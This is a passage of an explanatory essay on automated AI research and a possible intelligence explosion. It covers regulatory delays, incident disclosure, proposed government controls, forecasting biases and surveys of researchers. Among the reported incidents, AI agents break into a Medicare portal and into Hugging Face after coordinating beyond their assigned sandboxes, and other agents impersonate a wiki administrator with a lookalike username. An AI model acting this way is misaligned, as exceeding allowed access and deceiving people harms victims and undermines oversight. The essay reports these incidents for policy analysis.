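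Outside review took longer. METR published its opinion of the July models sixteen weeks after the date the opinion covered. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

Reviews can also lag behind new models. In an earlier review, in May, METR judged that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, posed very little risk of this kind. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research. Waiting to see whether anything goes wrong is reasonable if a company keeps the same model for years, but Anthropic had the much stronger Mythos Preview by April, before METR reached its judgment.

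### State laws and the White House accord

Three American states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report incidents. The governor of Illinois signed the third law in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, but these don't start until 2028.

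The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before those standards are final.

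The table shows how much AI progress, measured at the old pace, would happen during each delay. The middle column uses METR's estimate for Anthropic, and the last uses the pace from the two-year law example.

| Delay | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| New York's deadline for reporting an incident (3 days) | 6 days | 1 month |
| California's deadline for reporting an incident (15 days) | 1 month | 5 months |
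| From the start of METR's work at Anthropic to publication (12 weeks) | 6 months | 2.3 years |
| From signing the accord to the deadline for auditors (3 months) | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| From New York's enactment of its law to its start (about 12 months) | 2 years | 10 years |
| From signing the Illinois law to the first audits (about 17 months) | nearly 3 years | 14 years |

The largest figures in the last column are unlikely, because a software explosion might run into limits well before 17 months had passed. Most of the delays are still tolerable at twice the old pace, but only the reporting deadlines are tolerable at ten times the old pace.

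The AI Futures Project expects an AI to outperform the best human researchers in 2027. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year. If these forecasts are right, the accord's auditors and New York's reporting rules should be in place in time, but the Illinois audits would begin only after AI had taken over most of the research they were meant to examine. If these changes come two years later than forecast, the Illinois audits would also start in time.

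Even a law passed in time can fail to cover what matters. Chan and colleagues reviewed rules including the California and New York laws and the European Union's code of practice. They found that existing reporting requirements either do not properly cover AI that companies use in their own research or do not specify what to measure. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than a thousandth of 1% of the $131 billion that Anthropic has on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its accounts in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

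### How long incidents stay private

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The three-month delay was about six times as long as California gives companies to report an incident. Companies also make those reports to state officials in America, not to a foreign government whose systems an agent has entered.

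Another long silence followed an incident in May, when OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. Some posed as one of the site's administrators, using a username in which a Cyrillic letter replaced an identical-looking Latin one. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that this became public only in September, although OpenAI seems to have known for months.

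A larger incident became public sooner. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, coordinated with one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published an account in July, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research followed with a brief independent investigation in August. The victim was another well-known AI company, which probably made the incident harder to keep quiet for long.

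Advances in capability can stay private longer than break-ins because they don't necessarily have a victim. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos, and that it did not intend to release the model. Outsiders know about it because Anthropic chose to describe it. Brinsa argues that when a model helps build its successor, oversight has to happen after an internal advance and before its disclosure.

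Governments can sometimes find out more without passing a new law. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the evidence missing from METR's public assessment.

### What gives institutions more time

Institutions moved faster in 2026 than the argument about their slowness would suggest. California's law took effect about three months after enactment. The White House went from signing an accord to setting a deadline for auditors in about two months, and six competing companies agreed to it. These steps were quick partly because they imposed little on companies. California's law mainly requires companies to publish and report information, and companies can walk away from the voluntary accord. A law that could halt a company's research would face much stronger opposition.

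Governments could also use AI to read incident reports, draft rules and search a company's logs for trouble, and Chan and colleagues recommend working out how to do this safely. However, governments are slow to adopt new tools. Sceptics who expect organisations to take decades to adapt to AI find this reassuring about the economy, but ministries and regulators would be slow too. Regulators would still be buying older models while AI companies were using their newest ones.

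Physical deployment gives people more time. Someone has to build the factories, run the medical trials and put the robots to work, and authorities can step in at each of these points. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI that far surpasses people may not speed up technology very much if experiments and supply chains hold it back.

They also warn that physical delays can favour attackers over defenders. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. In computer security, where attack and defence are both largely digital, defenders have a better chance of keeping up. AI that improves AI software faces few physical delays, so institutions have the least time to respond to it.

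Developers could also give everyone more time by slowing down. Anthropic has said this would probably be good if there were an effective way to do it, and Brinsa reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to slow down. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, supports the company's warning but argues that it understates how hard this kind of AI would be to control.

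In Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve self-improvement. Governments that want a slower pace will therefore probably have to arrange it themselves.

### The September warning

On 28 September 2026 GovAI, an AI policy research centre, published the paper by Chan and colleagues that estimates how quickly automated research could accelerate. The press treated it as a warning from the founders of the field. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) names OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton among the paper's authors. Two of them work for the companies that are automating AI research fastest,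 which makes the warning harder to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding.

The paper's main point about policy is that an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, so governments should prepare their responses beforehand and carry them out as evidence comes in. The first priority is to collect information. Companies would report standard figures, such as the share of research that AI does and the rate at which algorithms improve. Auditors might work permanently inside the companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

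Governments would also need ways to slow an explosion down. Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and the means to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. They want countries to share incident reports and develop ways to check that others are keeping to an agreement. To cope with the consequences, they propose emergency plans for mass unemployment, international conflict or a loss of control over AI, and limits on how governments may use it.

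Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have drawbacks. An explosion could bring medical cures forward by years, so slowing it would delay them. A government might also use a badly designed power to hold back every company except its favourite. Checks on power might survive without new rules if capable AI spreads quickly and widely. Chan and colleagues offer most of their measures as options to consider, and do not specify how capable a company's AI must be before the stricter ones apply.

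That omission matters because responses prepared in advance need a trigger. In the example of the two-year law, if the legislature had already passed the law, the only delay would be the time an official needs to decide that the conditions hold. But that decision can be hard. Anthropic defined its threshold with some care, and its own answer still went from no to yes in three months. Even METR, with its access to internal data, would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or of 3. With that much uncertainty, a rule meant to take effect at a doubling could easily take effect a year early or not at all.

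Governments could respond in stages. Placing inspectors in a company is a small burden, so weak evidence would be enough to justify it, while a pause in research would need much more. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences. Inspectors already inside the company could also collect evidence for or against a pause as it appeared, instead of starting an investigation after signs of danger emerged.

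## The intuitions that divide people who see the same evidence

Inspectors inside an AI company would still have to interpret its figures, and people who study the same figures often disagree about what they mean. To isolate such disagreements, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how AI progress would accelerate and affect society if certain hypothetical developments occurred. Everyone starts from the same assumed facts, so their answers differ mostly because they interpret those facts differently. Much of that interpretation depends on intuitions that people rarely examine.

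### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky thinks people overestimate the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein because they usually compare humans only with other humans. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, he puts the two almost side by side. He argues from genetics that human brains share the same machinery and differ only in the details. A complex organ needs many genes that work together, and because sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, such an organ can evolve only if nearly every member of the species carries those genes. If he is right, an AI that had advanced from a mouse's level to the village idiot's would pass Einstein soon afterwards.

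Other people start from what humans can do, and to them the range of human ability looks very wide. AI Impacts has measured how long programs took to cross it. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives a figure of about 49 years, ending in 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded that of any human. That was nine years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The table adds results from *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and AI Impacts gives similar figures for draughts and the video game StarCraft.

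| Task | Range that AI crossed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | about 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than any human | over 30 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Most of these figures are evidence against a narrow range of human ability. Go programs took at most 19 years to reach a beginner's level and then more than 30 to pass the best players. Yudkowsky could answer that every champion was once a beginner with much the same brain, so board games measure the range of human skill rather than of human brains. That is true, but an AI that takes over AI research has to match people's skill, however they acquired it.

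AI could cross even a wide range quickly, though. If the hardware behind chess programs doubled in power every two years, it became about 24 million times as powerful over those 49 years. Google DeepMind's researchers estimate that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year, a rate that would produce the same increase in a little over seven years. Language models have advanced even faster in mathematics, going from unreliable addition in 2023 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

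The range of ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion runs from a competent research engineer to the best AI researchers. If AI takes several years to cross that range while investment keeps growing, Yudkowsky's scale will be hard to defend for AI research, the ability his argument most depends on. If AI crosses it in a few months, the board games will look like a poor guide to how quickly AI improves at research.

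### Which history to compare it with

Comparing AI to the evolution of the brain, the growth of the world economy or ordinary inventions leads to very different expectations. The chimpanzee argument, based on brain evolution, makes a sudden leap in ability seem natural. Hanson's periods of economic growth suggest a sharp acceleration that many people share in, while very large jumps are rare among ordinary inventions.

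People can agree on all of this and still make different forecasts because they weight the comparisons differently. Suppose two people both put the chance of a sudden leap at 70% if AI resembles the evolution of the brain, 30% if it resembles past changes in economic growth, and 5% if it resembles ordinary inventions. One gives the comparisons weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, and arrives at an overall chance of 49%. The other gives them weights of 10%, 20% and 70%, and arrives at 16.5%.

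A comparison with past cases is most reliable when the same causes are at work in the new one, so the weights are not just a matter of taste. In a 1994 study by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in about 34 days and took about 56. A student could have made a better estimate by asking how long last year's students took, since writing a thesis changes little from one year to the next.

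No precedent closely matches self-improving AI. Human evolution differs because evolution did not select apes for engineering, whereas companies train AI to be useful. Earlier inventions differ because they came from human inventors, whose numbers grew slowly. Chan and colleagues point out that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, and that fully automated AI research could expand its workforce as much in months or years.

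The record of past inventions is a good guide to AI that people improve, but it becomes less relevant as AI takes over the work. If AI came to do most of the research and progress still kept its old pace, that would be a strong reason to trust the record again.

### Trend lines and mechanisms

Some people forecast AI by extending trends. Others ask what a system would need in order to do a job, and whether anyone knows how to provide it. The second approach misled many people in October 2025. Wiblin recalls that people across the industry were talking about obstacles, such as AI's inability to keep learning after training, and saying that AI would have to become a hundred times as reliable before it could do significant jobs. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, although as far as he could tell nobody had removed any of the obstacles. Someone who had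 extended the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index would at least have expected progress to continue.

Extrapolating trends can also lead to absurd conclusions. In the five and a half months to mid-2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of 8,400%. Wiblin calculates that if this continued, the company's revenue would equal the world's entire output in early 2028.

Reasoning about mechanisms has worked best when it came with numbers. Fermi could calculate the layer at which his pile would become critical, and the size of the world economy limits how much any company can earn. The obstacles people named in 2025 were real weaknesses, but nobody could say how much AI would achieve despite them.

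Knowing the mechanism behind a trend can also help us judge how long the trend can last. Wiblin puts spending on AI infrastructure at about $600 billion in 2026. Google DeepMind estimates that spending on computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, infrastructure spending would exceed $9 trillion in 2029, about a twelfth of what the world now produces. Its growth therefore has to slow within a few years, unless AI makes the world much richer. Trends in capability that depend on this spending should then slow too, unless better algorithms make up the difference.

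People who trust trends should take a proposed mechanism more seriously if its supporters correctly predict when a trend will change. Those who reason from mechanisms should reconsider when AI keeps improving despite an obstacle they thought would stop it.

### Why people underestimate compound growth

People who extend a trend by intuition often underestimate growth that compounds, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In a 1975 experiment, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years, and asked what it would be five years later. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In experiments like this one, often two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct figure. Neither instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience of things that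 grow improved their answers.

Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff later paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers. In their 2016 paper, about a third of the participants seemed to ignore compounding entirely, and a simple graph did not help. In March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans imagined the spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear. Teaching participants about this mistake worked better than the graph had. They saw the growth as faster and were more willing to support social distancing.

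The error can be very large at the speeds common in AI. Suppose a time horizon has just risen from 6 hours to 12 in four months. Adding another 6 hours every four months gives 48 hours after two years, but continued doubling gives 768.

Specialists may make the same mistake. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of AI development. One of them, Stephanie Chan, writes that progress keeps surprising her however often she updates her predictions, which means her updates are too small if the surprises keep coming from the same direction.

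Some forecasts fit this pattern. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. The bias is only a partial explanation, because a percentage score can't compound for long. Revenue can keep compounding, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters underestimated revenue in 2025 but got benchmark scores about right.

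The bias is a tendency to misjudge compound growth, and it does not show that any particular curve will continue. The United States had about 190,000 confirmed coronavirus cases at the end of March 2020. If that number had kept doubling every four days, it would have reached the whole population by mid-May. The actual figure by then was about 1.4 million, partly because people had changed their behaviour.

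### Whether strangeness is evidence

Many people dismiss an intelligence explosion because it sounds like science fiction. This is somewhat reasonable, since most predictions of an imminent transformation of the world have failed, and AI researchers have a history of overpromising. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997.

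That history justifies a low starting probability, but evidence can raise it. Suppose someone gives a strange claim a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true, then sees evidence that is fifty times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises to about 5%, which is still low but far too high to ignore when the stakes are this large. Someone who rules out claims for being strange would stay at one in a thousand whatever evidence they saw.

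A prediction's strangeness is much weaker evidence against it when it only reflects what people are used to. In his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky argues that today's economic growth is abnormal. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for another 8,200 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's. So the recent past can't be a model for the long-run future. But the argument doesn't show when today's growth will end, and it could just as well give way to a slowdown as to an explosion.

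The reply that strange things have happened before is also weaker than it sounds, because most people remember aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, which worked, and have forgotten the strange ideas that failed. A doubter has more reason to reconsider when something equally strange happens that only the disputed theory predicted. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have sounded like science fiction to most AI researchers in 2023, but people who expect no explosion can also accept that AI is superhuman at mathematics.

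### Daily use and reports from the laboratories

For many people, the best evidence is the AI they use at work. One reader asked Patel whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. The reader had one and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel conceded that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. His argument requires only that AI research be an exception, because computers can check so much of it.

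Wiblin reports a rule of thumb from METR that helps to explain how both men could be right. When a model succeeds at half the tasks of a given length, it typically succeeds at about a third of them every time, a third some of the time and a third never. A person whose work consists of tasks the model can never do will see it fail every day, while a colleague with different tasks sees it succeed. Programmers at AI companies are more likely to see it succeed, because developers train models especially hard on coding. These programmers also get new models before the public does.

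The time horizon can also overstate how useful AI is to experienced staff. METR times people who are new to the software they're working on, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. For that person, an AI that completes a "ten-hour" task would save about an hour.

People inside the companies also see AI fail. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Yang, a researcher, told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and that AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

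Sceptical users would have good reason to change their minds if independent testers found that unreleased models could handle messy, poorly specified work. Insiders should become less confident if AI keeps failing at such work while its scores on well-defined tasks rise.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found that these views differ by employer. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewers asked how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what the risks were.

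Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. They disagreed mainly about how hard this would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvements, whereas academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Exceptions included a professor who saw nothing to stop AI from doing a doctoral student's work.

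Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement, and one had watched a series of objections to AI progress turn out to be false. One participant said that raising the subject in universities meant risking being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Academics attributed their caution to decades of unfulfilled promises and a culture that rewards criticism. Some participants pointed out that believers tend to join AI companies, which have a financial reason to exaggerate.

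The sample is too small and selective to show how common any of these views are. Field and colleagues found ten of the participants through personal contacts, including an AI safety training programme, which may have increased the number who were worried. They also classified the answers with help from Claude, which was made by a company that employed some people of the kind they were studying.

The interviews are still useful because participants said in advance what would change their minds. One professor named a program of 10,000 lines with no errors. A company researcher named a 40-hour time horizon and thought reaching it might take another five doublings, which at four months each meant spring 2027. By November 2026, the best models' time horizon was measured at about a working week on METR's longer tasks, and Claude had helped to produce a proof with 17 million lines of computer-checked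 code.

Neither result shows that AI can choose good research directions, which many participants expected to be harder than carrying out the research. One industry researcher wanted to see AI get better at evaluating ideas, especially in fields outside its training. Chan and colleagues report that AI can already beat experts at predicting which research ideas will work, but only in some situations.

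### A survey of 2,778 researchers

A much larger group answered AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which went to authors at leading AI conferences and journals. A random subset of 299 judged an argument for an intelligence explosion. It starts from the assumption that AI systems "do nearly all research and development", so that better AI speeds up technology, including AI itself. The argument concludes that technology could then be advancing more than ten times as fast in under five years. Asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct, the researchers answered as follows:

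| Answer | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

Although 53% saw at least about an even chance, 71% saw no more than that, so the field is less convinced than the first figure may suggest. With only 299 answers, the sampling error on the 53% is about six points either way. The wording also makes the argument easier to accept, because its premise is that AI already does nearly all the research and its conclusion is only that the acceleration "could" follow.

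Other random subsets were more cautious about sudden change. Asked to assume that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

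Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey answered it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation did not mention risk, which should have limited how much worried people were overrepresented. It adds that AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and that the results are still to come.

In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 55% of those asked thought concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

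All these answers predate reasoning models and useful agents, and opinion may have shifted since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ too much to measure the change, but researchers seem to have become more uneasy about the pace.
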